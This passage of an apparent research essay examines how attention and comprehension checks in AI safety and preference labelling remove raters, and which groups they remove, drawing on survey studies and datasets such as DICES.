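The result shows that the checks can't stop such an agent, but not how many participants use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and similar papers overstated their case and confused different risks. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating online surveys, and an outside researcher called the analysis "rigorous". Two of the study's authors work at Prolific, which has a stake in this argument because it advertises its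 participants as fully human. One of them, Andrew Gordon, also signed the reply to Westwood. These ties don't make the finding wrong, but they are a reason to want a replication by someone else.

Even without an autonomous agent, a rater can paste each conversation into a chatbot and copy its verdict, then answer the instructed items by hand. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), participants report routinely using language models on study tasks.

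Checks based on agreement may even favour raters who copy a chatbot's answers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three trained coders, who were the researchers themselves. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders substantially less. If safety labelling works the same way, raters who copy a chatbot could score better than those who read every conversation and decide for themselves.

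Whether this spoils the labels depends on what they are meant to measure. A chatbot may apply a clear policy quite well, but its labels can't show what adults in a particular country think of a reply, or whether a tired human reader would misunderstand it.

### When a comprehension check measures opinion

Comprehension checks test more directly whether a person understood the text, but the answer can still depend on what the person already believed. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, had participants read an invented news story in which the economy was either declining or prospering, then say which of the two the story described. Their answers reflected what they already believed about the economy.

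Deleting the people who answered wrongly can then make a story seem to have an effect when it had none. Suppose 100 people read each story, and half of each group are optimists about the economy and half are pessimists. In the prosperity group, 20 pessimists say the story was about decline. In the decline group, 20 optimists say it was about prosperity. After the researcher deletes these 40 people, optimists make up 62.5% of the prosperity group (50 of 80) and 37.5% of the decline group (30 of 80). Readers of the prosperity story will look more optimistic, even if neither story changed anyone's view. Varaine instead advises researchers to measure attention before people see the story.

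Safety labelling could have the same problem. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to fast before a wedding, and it gives a cautious answer about drinking enough water. To check comprehension, researchers ask raters, "Did the chatbot encourage the user to fast?" The intended answer is no, but a rater who thinks chatbots should never discuss fasting may answer yes because they consider practical advice a form of encouragement. Excluding everyone who answered yes would remove some people who misread the reply, along with some of the people most worried about it.

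The answer to a question such as "What did the chatbot tell the user to drink?" is less likely to depend on how safe the rater thinks the conversation is, because a worried rater and a relaxed one would both answer "water". But a rater could find that answer by scanning for one word. Questions about the overall meaning of a reply test understanding better, but their answers are harder to separate from the safety label itself.

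Known-answer items have this problem in a stronger form, because the check is itself a label. Nakamura and colleagues found that their three trained coders disagreed mostly on particular texts, and that labels from language models and crowd workers also differed more on those texts. Clarifying a vague rulebook made people agree more. This suggests that many "wrong" answers on difficult texts are defensible readings of an unclear text or rule, and that careful, trained people give them too.

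Researchers can try to keep difficult texts out of their checks by choosing items that nobody disputes. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 online posts from their own cultural perspective. Each rater's batch also contained two instructed-answer items and, as hidden checks, two posts that every earlier rater in all five countries had labelled the same way. The dataset includes labels only from raters who passed all four checks.

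This is a fairer test than a disputed post with an expert label, but unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. A finished post has 25 labels, five from each country. Even if all 25 agree, it is plausible that about 11% of similar people would disagree (if 11% did, 25 raters would still all agree about one time in 20). At that rate, a check using two such posts would exclude up to 21% of raters for an honest opinion. The true figure is probably much lower for blatant slurs, but the unanimous vote alone doesn't show that.

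Posts that everyone agrees on are also unlikely to test the understanding that matters most. Only 56.2% of the posts in the full dataset received the same majority label in all five countries. Lee and colleagues traced the disagreements mostly to different interpretations of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics. A rater who takes every joke literally could pass both hidden checks if neither post contains one. In item response theory, such checks are easy items, which can identify raters who click at random but can't show who understands the difficult posts.

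The method also gives early raters some control over who can join them. Lee and colleagues started with checks based on posts that people in a pilot study had agreed on, and added new ones as more labels came in. They kept only raters who matched the existing consensus, and those raters then helped decide which posts became the next checks. If the first raters all missed something offensive in a post, a later rater who noticed it would fail that check.

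### What share of failures are careless?

Researchers seldom know a check's error rates, but they can calculate what different rates would imply. Let c be the share of raters who are careless, s the share of careless raters who fail the check (its sensitivity), and f the share of careful raters who fail it (the false-failure rate). Then:

share of failures who are careless = cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

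Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raters are careless, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly failing 5% of the careful raters. The check then fails 80 careless raters and 45 of the 900 careful ones, so 36% of the 125 raters it removes were careful.

| Careless raters | Careless raters who fail | Careful raters who fail | Share of failures who are careless | Careless share among raters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
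| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 80% | 15% | 70% | 9.2% |

*What an exclusion would do under different assumptions about the raters and the check.*

The false-failure rate of 15% in the second row is close to what the finding by Silber and colleagues implies. If 61% of failures are deliberate, at most 39% can be careless, so 80 careless failures would imply about 125 deliberate ones, or 14% of the careful raters. The real rate for paid raters is probably lower, because they have more to lose. But careful raters can also fail because a screener is difficult or badly worded.

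Raising the share of careful raters who fail the check from 5% to 15% hardly changes the share of careless raters among those who remain (2.3% and 2.5%). A researcher can therefore see a clear improvement in the cleaned data without noticing that the check removed more careful raters than careless ones. The money spent on those careful raters is lost. Removing them also changes whose judgements the dataset contains if they have different views from the other raters or read English less easily.

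A common precaution is to exclude only raters who fail two checks. If the results are independent, 64 careless raters in the first example would fail both checks, but only about two careful ones would, so 97% of those excluded would be careless. But 36 careless raters would stay, compared with 20 if failing one check were enough to exclude them.

But careful raters often fail checks for reasons that persist from one check to the next. A rater who fails one wordy screener because of limited English may well fail the next, as may one who refuses on principle to follow trick instructions. In the extreme case, the same 45 careful raters fail both checks, while careless raters still fail each one independently. Then only 59% of the people excluded are careless, down from 64% with a single check.

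## How many people fail, and who are they?

If the same careful raters keep failing checks, what they have in common matters. Most of the evidence about who fails comes from surveys, which routinely collect people's age, sex and education.

### Failure rates

Failure rates in surveys range from about 1%, for Pew Research Center's "Silver" item, to well over half. In American national samples, between a third and a half of people typically fail a screener. *Please do not answer if you are reading this* (Paas and Morren, 2018) reported that about a third of people in two online studies failed a check that told them to skip a question. *Comparing respondents who passed versus failed an Instructional Manipulation Check* (Rubio Juan and Revilla, 2021) analysed a Spanish survey about climate policy in which nearly 58% failed.

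Much of this range probably comes from differences in the checks. Lundmark examined 66 data collections by American university laboratories, all using opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Overall, 40% of 194,433 people failed, but the failure rate ranged from 13% in one data collection to 66% in another. Some checks openly told people which answer to choose, while others hid the instruction at the end of a long paragraph. One type asked people whether researchers should use their data, so people failed only if they admitted to not paying attention.

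Second chances also greatly reduce the number of people who fail. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (Siritzky, Cox and colleagues, 2023), participants who answered a check wrongly got feedback and tried again. They failed only if they needed four attempts at one check, or at least seven attempts across all three. Only 33 people failed, and 919 met all the study's criteria.

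People also miss instructions more often when the text is longer. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom gave a screener to 4,026 members of a panel recruited by random sampling from the German population. The question was how they would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union, but an instruction near the end of the introductory text told them to click on the survey's logo instead. The researchers varied the length of this text at random. When it had 58 words, 79% of people clicked on the logo. This fell to 65% with one added paragraph, 57.5% with two, and 41% in the longest version, which had 347 words, fewer than many chatbot replies.

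The researchers used different checks on different topics, so these figures don't show that people in Spain pay less attention than people in Germany. Anduiza and Galais Gonzàlez (2017), in *Answering without reading*, followed a Spanish online panel from 2011 to 2015 and found that passing depended mainly on how hard the screener was, on people's own motivation to answer the survey, and on whether they had failed before. A failure rate is therefore weak evidence about a group unless everyone took the same check.

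### Age, sex, education and race

Everyone in Rettig and Blom's panel took a version of the same check, and each version went to a similar mix of people. Comparing the whole sample with those who passed gives an approximate pass rate for each group.

| Group | Passed |
|---|---|
| Under 29 | 54% |
| 49 to 58 | 64% |
| Over 68 | 61% |
| Men | 57% |
| Women | 65% |
| Lowest level of education | 52% |
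| Highest level of education | 66% |
| Panel members for four to six years | 56% |
| New panel members | 66% |
| Using a computer or tablet | 59% |
| Using a smartphone | 66% |

*Approximate pass rates in the German experiment, averaged over the four text lengths.*

Most of these differences remained when Rettig and Blom accounted for people's other characteristics. The odds of passing (the number who passed for each person who failed) were about twice as high for the most educated as for the least educated. They were 2.6 times as high for people aged 49 to 58 as for people under 29, and 1.4 times as high for women as for men.

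Excluding everyone who failed would discard 39% of the sample but change its make-up much less. The share of women would rise from 48.2% to 51.6%, while the share of people under 29 would fall from 13.3% to 11.8% and that of the least educated group from 15.5% to 13.2%. The least educated group would lose about a seventh of its share, on top of any shortfall in recruitment, though the rater pool would still look fairly representative at a glance.

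The Spanish findings on age and education are similar. According to *The science of attention checks*, a guide by the survey company SurveyEngine, the people who failed in Anduiza and Galais Gonzàlez's panel were younger, less educated and less interested in the topic than those who passed. They were also more like the average member of the public. Excluding them would therefore be counterproductive in a study meant to describe the public, and Anduiza and Galais Gonzàlez concluded that exclusion adds another source of bias to descriptive results.

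In Rubio Juan and Revilla's survey, people who passed differed from those who failed on seven of 18 variables. Two were demographic (education and the size of the person's town) and five were attitudes. At the usual significance threshold, about one of the 18 would differ by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all seven. The attitude differences are harder to interpret, because people who don't read the questions also answer questions about their attitudes carelessly. Some of those who failed may hold the same views as everyone else but have clicked a different answer.

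In a 2014 US study, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that young people, men and Black respondents failed screeners more often. Some researchers who cite the study say less educated people also failed more often, while Rettig and Blom read it as showing hardly any difference by education.

Other studies found smaller gaps or none. Rettig and Blom list three in which men and women were equally attentive, including those by Oppenheimer and colleagues and by Gummer and colleagues. They also list two that found no difference by age, but the participants in one of these, by Oppenheimer and colleagues, were students and probably too close in age to show much. Gummer and colleagues found that experienced survey-takers were slightly more attentive, the opposite of the German result. Rettig and Blom add that most earlier studies used opt-in panels or students, so the lack of a gap could reflect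 who volunteered.

In five American studies in 2019 and 2020, people read a short news-like passage and answered factual questions about it. The number of correct answers had no consistent relationship with education, party, ideology or interest in politics. Older people generally did better, but in one sample those who passed were only slightly older than the sample as a whole, with an average age of 49 compared with 46. Non-white participants generally scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower than white participants. The researchers considered these relationships modest because the correlations were weak.

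Even if race is only weakly correlated with passing a check, excluding the raters who fail can noticeably reduce a minority's share of the pool. Suppose non-white people make up 30% of a rater pool, and 50% of them pass, compared with 65% of white people. After exclusion, they make up about 25% of the pool. A project that had paid extra to recruit 300 non-white raters out of 1,000 would be left with 150 out of 605.

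The lack of a link with party is more reassuring for political surveys than for safety labels. Two Democrats may disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss lethal doses, so a check can remove more people on one side of that question without changing the balance between parties. Comprehension checks could do this directly if people's answers depend on what they already believe, as Varaine found with an invented news story.

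### What the length experiment implies for long conversations

Rettig and Blom found no sign that longer texts affect some groups more than others. Every group became less likely to pass as the text grew, and the gaps in odds between groups stayed about the same. So there is no evidence that long conversations are especially hard for less educated raters, for example.

Longer texts can change the make-up of the raters who remain, even when the ratio between the groups' odds of passing stays the same. Suppose a project starts with equal numbers of raters with little education and with a lot, and the more educated always have twice the odds of passing. On a short text, 70% of the less educated and 82% of the more educated pass, so the less educated make up 46% of those who remain. On a long text, the rates are 30% and 46%, and the less educated make up 39%, even though they have not become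 more careless relative to the other group.

Rettig and Blom compared the people who passed at each length and found few differences in their make-up. This is evidence against a large effect, but only about 410 people passed the longest version, too few to rule out a shift of a few percentage points.

Raters also have a different job from survey respondents. Most Germans already had an opinion about the European Union, and Rettig and Blom acknowledge that some may have skipped the text for that reason. Those respondents could still have answered sincerely, but a rater can't have a sincere opinion about a chatbot's fourth reply without reading it, although a topic such as suicide may tempt some raters to press "unsafe" straight away. Raters are paid to read the conversation, so they probably skip it less than 59% of the time, but when they do, the label tells us less than a survey answer would.

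### Causes that checks can't separate

*Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension* (Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar, 2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people as they filled in a travel questionnaire, to find out whether people who fail a screener don't read it or don't understand it. Everyone passed an 11-word check, but six failed a 105-word one that told them, at the end of a paragraph, not to answer the question. An average reader would need about 21 seconds to read the paragraph. Two of the six spent two and eight seconds on it, and one of these said he had "scanned it". Three others spent between 23 and 60 seconds. The slowest of them said he had read the instruction twice, then checked again that he had ticked every activity from his last holiday.

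All the participants worked or studied at a university and had at least one degree, and they knew that a camera was recording their eyes. If people like these can read a screener carefully and still fail it, weaker readers presumably do so more often. However, the study had only six failures, so it shows that miscomprehension happens but not how common it is.

In Rettig and Blom's much larger sample, about 18% of the people who failed had spent long enough on the page to have read it at a fairly quick pace. Of this group, 25.3% had the lowest level of education, compared with 15.5% of the whole sample. Some of them may have struggled with the text, though others may have left the page open while doing something else.

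Babakhani and colleagues suggest that a short time spent on a check indicates inattention and a long one miscomprehension. That seems sensible for someone who spends two seconds or a full minute, but it works less well in between, and a fixed time limit used alone introduces its own bias. Rettig and Blom tried a limit of 300 milliseconds per word, which flagged about 10% of the sample even though these people had passed the screener. Of those, 43.8% were highly educated, compared with 33.2% of the full sample, probably because they read faster. The limit also missed many less educated people who had failed the screener. The two errors roughly cancelled out, so the remaining sample had almost the same mix of education as the original, and checking only that mix would not have revealed the problem.

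Second-language readers probably have similar difficulties, but survey panels are a poor source of evidence about them. People who struggle to read German were probably less likely to join the panel for the German-language survey. Labelling projects that recruit worldwide may well have more second-language raters than the surveys that produced these failure rates.

The 33 people whom Siritzky and colleagues excluded for failing attention checks reported more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety than the 919 who met all the criteria. They also described themselves as more impulsive and less conscientious. The differences were moderate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the excluded person would report more ADHD symptoms about 63% of the time and more OCD symptoms about 69% of the time, where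 50% would mean no difference.

These scores come from the same questionnaires that the excluded people may not have read. Most people report few symptoms, so somebody who clicks at random will tend to score higher than average and look as if they have several disorders. Siritzky and colleagues plausibly argue that people with ADHD find long, repetitive tasks harder, and labelling sessions are long and repetitive. To test this properly, researchers would need diagnoses made before the study, or symptoms reported on another day by people who were clearly paying attention.

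Careful people can miss an instruction because their screen is small. In YouGov's experiment, removing the line break raised the pass rate by about seven percentage points, mainly by helping people with small screens, who probably had to scroll to see the whole text. YouGov notes that people who use phones for surveys tend to be younger, poorer and less educated. A badly laid-out check could therefore remove more of these people even if they were just as careful as others. In the German experiment, however, smartphone users passed more often than people with larger screens.

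Low pay could have a similar effect. A rater who needs three quick tasks to cover a bus fare has more reason to skim than one who labels conversations out of curiosity. If poorer people are more often in that position, a check will remove more of them because of their circumstances, though their hurried labels may still be bad. Better conditions may help some of them pass. Paas and Morren reduced failures from about a third to about a fifth with tools designed to increase attention, so a good part of the failures did not come from fixed traits of the participants.

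Distrust is a more speculative explanation for failed checks. An instruction to ignore a question and click on a logo looks a little like a trick, so people with reason to be wary of tricks may not comply. Silber and colleagues found that more people pass when they are given an understandable reason for the check. If some communities trust researchers less, they could fail more often, but a higher failure rate alone wouldn't show that distrust was the cause.

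### People who misstate their age or ethnicity

The evidence about age, race and education depends on people telling the truth about themselves. In 2024, Pew Research Center warned that opt-in polls are especially unreliable for young and Hispanic adults, because people who give bogus answers often claim to belong to these groups. Hardly anyone in the United States is licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, but in one of Pew's opt-in surveys, 12% of people who said they were under 30 claimed to be, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

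Some people may lie about their background to get into surveys that need particular groups, while others click whichever answer is nearest. This distorts the data on small groups most, because a few careless clicks can account for a large share of the people counted in them. In a large American election survey in 2022, people who said they belonged to a small minority were more likely to contradict themselves on questions about abortion or the police.

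Respondents who make up their answers could make a check look biased against a group when it isn't. Suppose a hard screener fails 40% of genuine respondents, whatever their ethnicity, and 80% of bogus ones. If 24% of those who say they are Hispanic are bogus, and hardly anyone else is, about 50% of the apparent Hispanic group will fail, compared with about 40% of everyone else. Bogus respondents would account for the entire gap of ten percentage points. If 12% were bogus, as among young people, the gap would be about five points. For a 20-point gap, half the group would have to be bogus.

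On easy checks, bogus respondents can account for nearly all of the apparent bias. If 16% of bogus respondents and 0.8% of genuine ones fail an item like "Silver", 4.4% of the apparent Hispanic group will fail it, more than five times the rate for everyone else. But about 86% of the people removed from that group would be bogus, so deleting their answers would make the group's results more accurate.

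Panels that people can't simply sign up for help show how much of the pattern false answers explain. In the German panel, which was one of these, men, young people and the less educated still failed more often. One of the five American studies with factual questions also used a national panel recruited by random sampling. The race gap was larger in that sample than in any of the others, but age made no significant difference. So false answers may explain much of the age gap in American opt-in samples, but they don't explain the race gap or the German results well. The American national sample had only several hundred people, so its lack of a significant age gap is not strong evidence.

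Platforms that supply raters are more like opt-in panels, since people sign up for the work and describe themselves. If a check removes 50% of a project's Hispanic raters and 40% of the others, the project could be losing Hispanic viewpoints or removing people who falsely claimed to be Hispanic. Asking for the same information twice can expose some of the false claims. Babakhani and colleagues give the example of a respondent who reports being 50 in one answer and born in 2000 in another. Raters who give consistent details are more likely to belong to the groups they named. If the Hispanic raters among them also fail more often than the others, the project has reason to worry that its check is removing Hispanic viewpoints.

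## What do safety and preference datasets remove, and from whom?

Few labelling projects publish who fails their checks, though they have as much reason as survey researchers to find out. Even papers that describe their remaining raters in detail may report little about those removed beyond their number.

### Rules in recent datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 preference labels from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four replies, and the instructions told them to rely only on their own opinion.

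Raters first completed ten practice tasks. Attention tests, in which only one reply was relevant to the request, made up 9.4% of tasks. For example, a user asks for an essay for a school science project and gets an essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a Mediterranean cruise. These tests suit a project meant to collect people's own preferences, since hardly anyone could honestly prefer an irrelevant reply. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. This rule is lenient, because someone who did exactly ten tasks would see about one test on average.

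The project also set pass marks for whole queues of raters rather than individuals. Each queue had 500 people from one country and language. It could start the main task only after its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of their written explanations as medium or high quality. Zhang and colleagues say they mainly tried to improve quality by giving raters more guidance, but they also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. That is about 9% of all raters if the 3,603 are those who remained.

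The check on written explanations is the one most likely to remove good raters. In the main phase, raters explained 28% of their choices in writing, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted them in or seemed to have used AI. Everyone had to write the explanations in English so that the company supplying the raters could audit them, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. A Brazilian who chose carefully between four Portuguese replies could look careless because her written English was weak. The company had screened raters for some English, which should make this rarer, but only by excluding the people with the weakest English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not represent places where people don't speak English.

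They publish the age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics of the raters who stayed, but not of the 350 they removed. Of those who stayed, only 12% of the American raters and 4% of the Indian raters were 55 or over. Many people in this age group had trouble with the labelling software and needed help by video call, and their work often arrived late or unfinished. Some may have given up without failing a check.

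In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed a much larger share, about 25% of their recruits. They kept 1,095 people, so they must have removed roughly 365. They had recruited Americans and Germans through Prolific to rate AI replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness.

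The researchers removed people on three main grounds. The first was failing the attention checks, which told people to select "Neutral" or "Strongly Agree" if they were reading carefully. The researchers don't make clear whether one mistake was enough. The second was finishing in under five minutes, when the people they kept took a median of about ten. The third was giving a reply the same rating on all five scales. This is reasonable evidence against someone who strongly agrees that a reply is both toxic and helpful. But a careful person could disagree with all five statements about a bland, useless reply, because it isn't toxic, biased, helpful, sensitive or emotionally aware.

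The 25% doesn't include people who were kept out of the study from the start, since Ali and colleagues accepted only Prolific members with an approval rating above 95%. Researchers on Prolific can reject work for failed attention checks, so a person who has failed too many in other studies may never see the invitation. Careful people who keep failing checks because of poor eyesight or limited English could lose access to much of this work.

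Only 208 of the remaining participants (19%) called themselves conservative or rather conservative, compared with 587 (54%) who were liberal or rather liberal. Ali and colleagues attribute the shortage of conservatives, older adults and gender minorities to the usual difficulties of recruiting online, which probably explain most of it. But they removed more people than there were conservatives left in the sample. If half of those removed had been conservative, conservatives would have made up 27% of everyone recruited. Without a profile of the people removed, it is impossible to tell how much the checks contributed to the shortage.

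Rules can also conflict with what a project is trying to learn. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* set out to compare how groups such as veterans, mothers and non-binary people judge distress in Reddit posts. Participants first labelled ten practice posts, and anyone who disagreed with the reference labels on more than three was excluded. The reference labels came from one of the researchers and two computer science students, who had picked posts they felt confident about. Someone who disagrees with the reference labels on 30% of such posts has about a 35% chance of failing. The project called this a comprehension check, and it probably did catch people who hadn't learned the definitions, but it also removed people for disagreeing with the research team, even though the study was about how communities disagree.

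The same project's screening flagged 38% of the people who began the study, apparently for selecting and copying text. Some of them may only have been highlighting text to keep their place.

Removing one rater from a small project can remove a large share of its viewpoints. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and kept six after a qualification test of 50 comments. In the main round, 3,800 comments each got a label from only one of the six. If one of the two rejected people had a stricter idea of hostility, the dataset lost an eighth of the viewpoints it might have had.

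| Project | Grounds for removal | Raters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Two failed attention tests, repeatedly poor explanations, suspected use of AI | More than 350 (about 9%) |
| Ali and colleagues | Failed attention checks, under five minutes, identical ratings | About 25% |
| *Whose Assessment of Distress?* | More than three mismatches on ten practice posts, copied text, two failed attention checks | 38% flagged at screening |
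| Hakimi and colleagues | Qualification test | 2 of 8 |

*Removal rules and rates in four recent projects. Two of them collected labels on social media posts rather than AI conversations.*

The removal rates depend at least as much on the exclusion rules as on the raters. Community Alignment trained its raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, while *Whose Assessment of Distress?* paid $10, so the two groups probably also differed in motivation.

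### The 19 raters removed from DICES

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because it reports the make-up of the rater pool before and after exclusions. The researchers wanted 120 Americans, split equally among 12 groups that combined three generations with four ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123, including 16 who described themselves as multiracial. Everyone rated all 350 conversations, which were up to five turns long, and judged only the chatbot's last reply.

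Each safety label was derived from a rater's answers to 16 questions, which covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the label "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label was "unsure". The median time was two minutes per conversation, or nearly 12 hours for the full set.

The quality review came after all this work. Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each rater had taken less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time (60, 40 or 30 seconds). They compared this with other signs in the rater's behaviour and picked out 19 people by hand. Their examples of low-quality work are spending suspiciously little time and giving every conversation the same label. They don't give a cutoff, so another team with the same data might have removed somewhat different people.

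They did not remove raters for disagreeing with the experts. Doing so could have left no raters. Among the 104 raters who stayed, the majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases, the experts had chosen "unsafe" and the majority "safe".

Aroyo and colleagues don't describe the 19 removed raters as a group, but the difference between the published counts before and after removal shows who they were.

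| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share of group removed | Share of pool before | Share of pool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% | 49.6% | 45.2% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% | 50.4% | 54.8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% | 17.9% | 21.2% |
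| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% | 45.5% | 47.1% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% | 29.3% | 26.9% |
| Gen X or older | 31 | 4 | 13% | 25.2% | 26.0% |

*Raters removed from the 350-conversation part of DICES, calculated from the published counts.*

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed. If sex had nothing to do with removal, a gap at least this unlikely would arise about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03). Multiplying the unrounded p-value by three, a cautious correction for comparing three characteristics, gives about 8%. The gap may well be real, but 19 people are too few to show it.

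None of the 19 raters Aroyo and colleagues removed were Latine. If the 19 had been picked at random, the chance of missing all 22 Latine raters would have been 1.7%. But it would have been striking for any of the five ethnic groups to lose nobody, and the chance of that happening to at least one group is about 9%. The difference between Black and White raters is about one person, and the differences between generations are well within what chance would produce.

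The removals in DICES only partly match the pattern in surveys. Men failed more often in the German experiment and in the 2014 American study, as they did in DICES. Young people also failed more often in those two studies, but in DICES the youngest generation lost a smaller share of its raters than millennials did. Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic, so we would expect several removals among Latine raters, but there were none. Bogus respondents may have been rare in DICES, because its consent form asked for a full name, a signature and an email address.

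The rules could explain the gap between men and women even if both rated with equal care. The harshest and the most permissive raters are the most likely to give every conversation the same label. Ali and colleagues found that men tended to rate replies as less toxic than women did. If men in DICES were also more permissive, more of them would have labelled every conversation "safe", even if they had read every word. The released data still include the 19 raters' labels and timings, so anyone could check whether the 14 men mostly rated quickly, mostly gave uniform labels, or both.

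Recruitment distorted the pool more than removal did. Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit about 40 people from each generation, but they recruited 56 from Gen Z and only 31 from Gen X or older. Gen Z's share was therefore 12 percentage points too high before they removed anyone, and removal added less than two points. The result might be different for education and native language. Their demographic survey asked about both, but the published breakdown covers only gender, ethnicity and age.

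Aroyo and colleagues give even less information about removals from the larger part of DICES, which contains 990 conversations labelled by 93 people in India and 80 in the United States. They removed 13 of these 173 raters but don't report how many of the 13 came from each country.

### The comprehension question in DICES

Before the safety questions, DICES raters answered a question about the conversation as a whole, covering whether it was in English, whether it was comprehensible and whether they were familiar with the topic. They could also choose "none of the above". Researchers could therefore connect each safety label with the rater's own report of having understood the text, which most datasets don't allow.

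There is no sign that any rater was removed, or any label discarded, because of this question. Aroyo and colleagues don't mention it when they explain how they identified low-quality raters. They give only examples of their criteria, so they could have used it in their review, but its purpose seems to have been to describe the conversations.

Asking raters whether a conversation was comprehensible would have been a poor test of whether they understood it. A rater who missed the sarcasm in a reply would sincerely answer "comprehensible", while an answer of "not comprehensible" could mean that the rater had correctly recognised the chatbot's reply as nonsense. Being unfamiliar with a topic is also different from misunderstanding the conversation, since someone who has never heard of a politician can still recognise an insult. Removing people based on their answers would also have penalised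 honest raters, because anyone who wanted to stay in the study could have ticked "comprehensible" every time.

The answers are more useful for analysis. The paper doesn't report whether raters who found a conversation incomprehensible were more likely to call it unsafe, but the released data include both answers from every rater for every conversation. A simple comparison would be misleading, because confusing conversations may also be more dangerous, and some raters may be quick both to say they are confused and to see harm. Since every rater labelled every conversation, a researcher could account for both problems by comparing raters who did and didn't understand the same conversation and adjusting for how often each rater chose "unsafe" elsewhere.

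If raters who reported confusion mostly answered "unsure", deleting their labels would change little, since only about 6% of all labels were "unsure". But if they tended to choose "unsafe" as a precaution, deleting their labels would make the chatbot look safer and could also hide that people had found its replies confusing.

### Do different groups give different labels?

Losing more men than women affects the labels only if men and women label differently. Aroyo and colleagues examined this with multilevel models, which estimate differences between groups while accounting for how strict each rater is and how bad each conversation is. They concluded that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgements more than others, and found that raters in a diverse pool disagree more.

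The researchers also measured how much raters agreed with others in their own ethnic group. On one standard measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than raters in the other groups did. On two other measures, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Especially careful rating could explain both why the Latine raters agreed so much and why none of them were removed, but people can also agree because they have similar views.

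Ali and colleagues give more exact figures for group differences. They compared men with women while holding age, politics, ethnicity and country constant, and analyzed each of the other characteristics in the same way. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if a woman has a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a similar man has about a 45% chance.

Some of the other differences were larger. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. For sensitivity, their odds were 58% higher. Conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating on each scale. People aged 51 to 60 found the replies less helpful than people under 31 did. With 70 comparisons, chance alone could produce some differences. But seven had p-values of about 0.01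 or less, and chance would usually produce one or none that low.

On toxicity, the scale closest to an ordinary safety label, the only clear difference was between men and women. Black and White participants gave almost identical toxicity ratings, and so did liberals and conservatives, allowing for chance. But the prompts were all about gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training. A dataset about policing or religion might show differences between other groups.

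These differences are too small for the change in the DICES pool to matter much. Removing raters raised the share of women by 4.4 percentage points. If women call 35% of replies unsafe and men 30%, that raises the overall unsafe rate by about 0.2 points. Even if the gap were 20 points, the rate would rise by less than one point.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Small differences between groups could still add up when a developer trains a model on thousands of ratings. Ali and colleagues tested this by training seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Each group contributed the same number of ratings, so that larger groups would not have more influence.

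Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the replies' emotional awareness by about five points, and so did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. The effects were limited to the quality being rated; for example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

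Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because a rater who already finds an ordinary reply considerate will rate it highly, and training on that rating won't push the model towards a more considerate reply.

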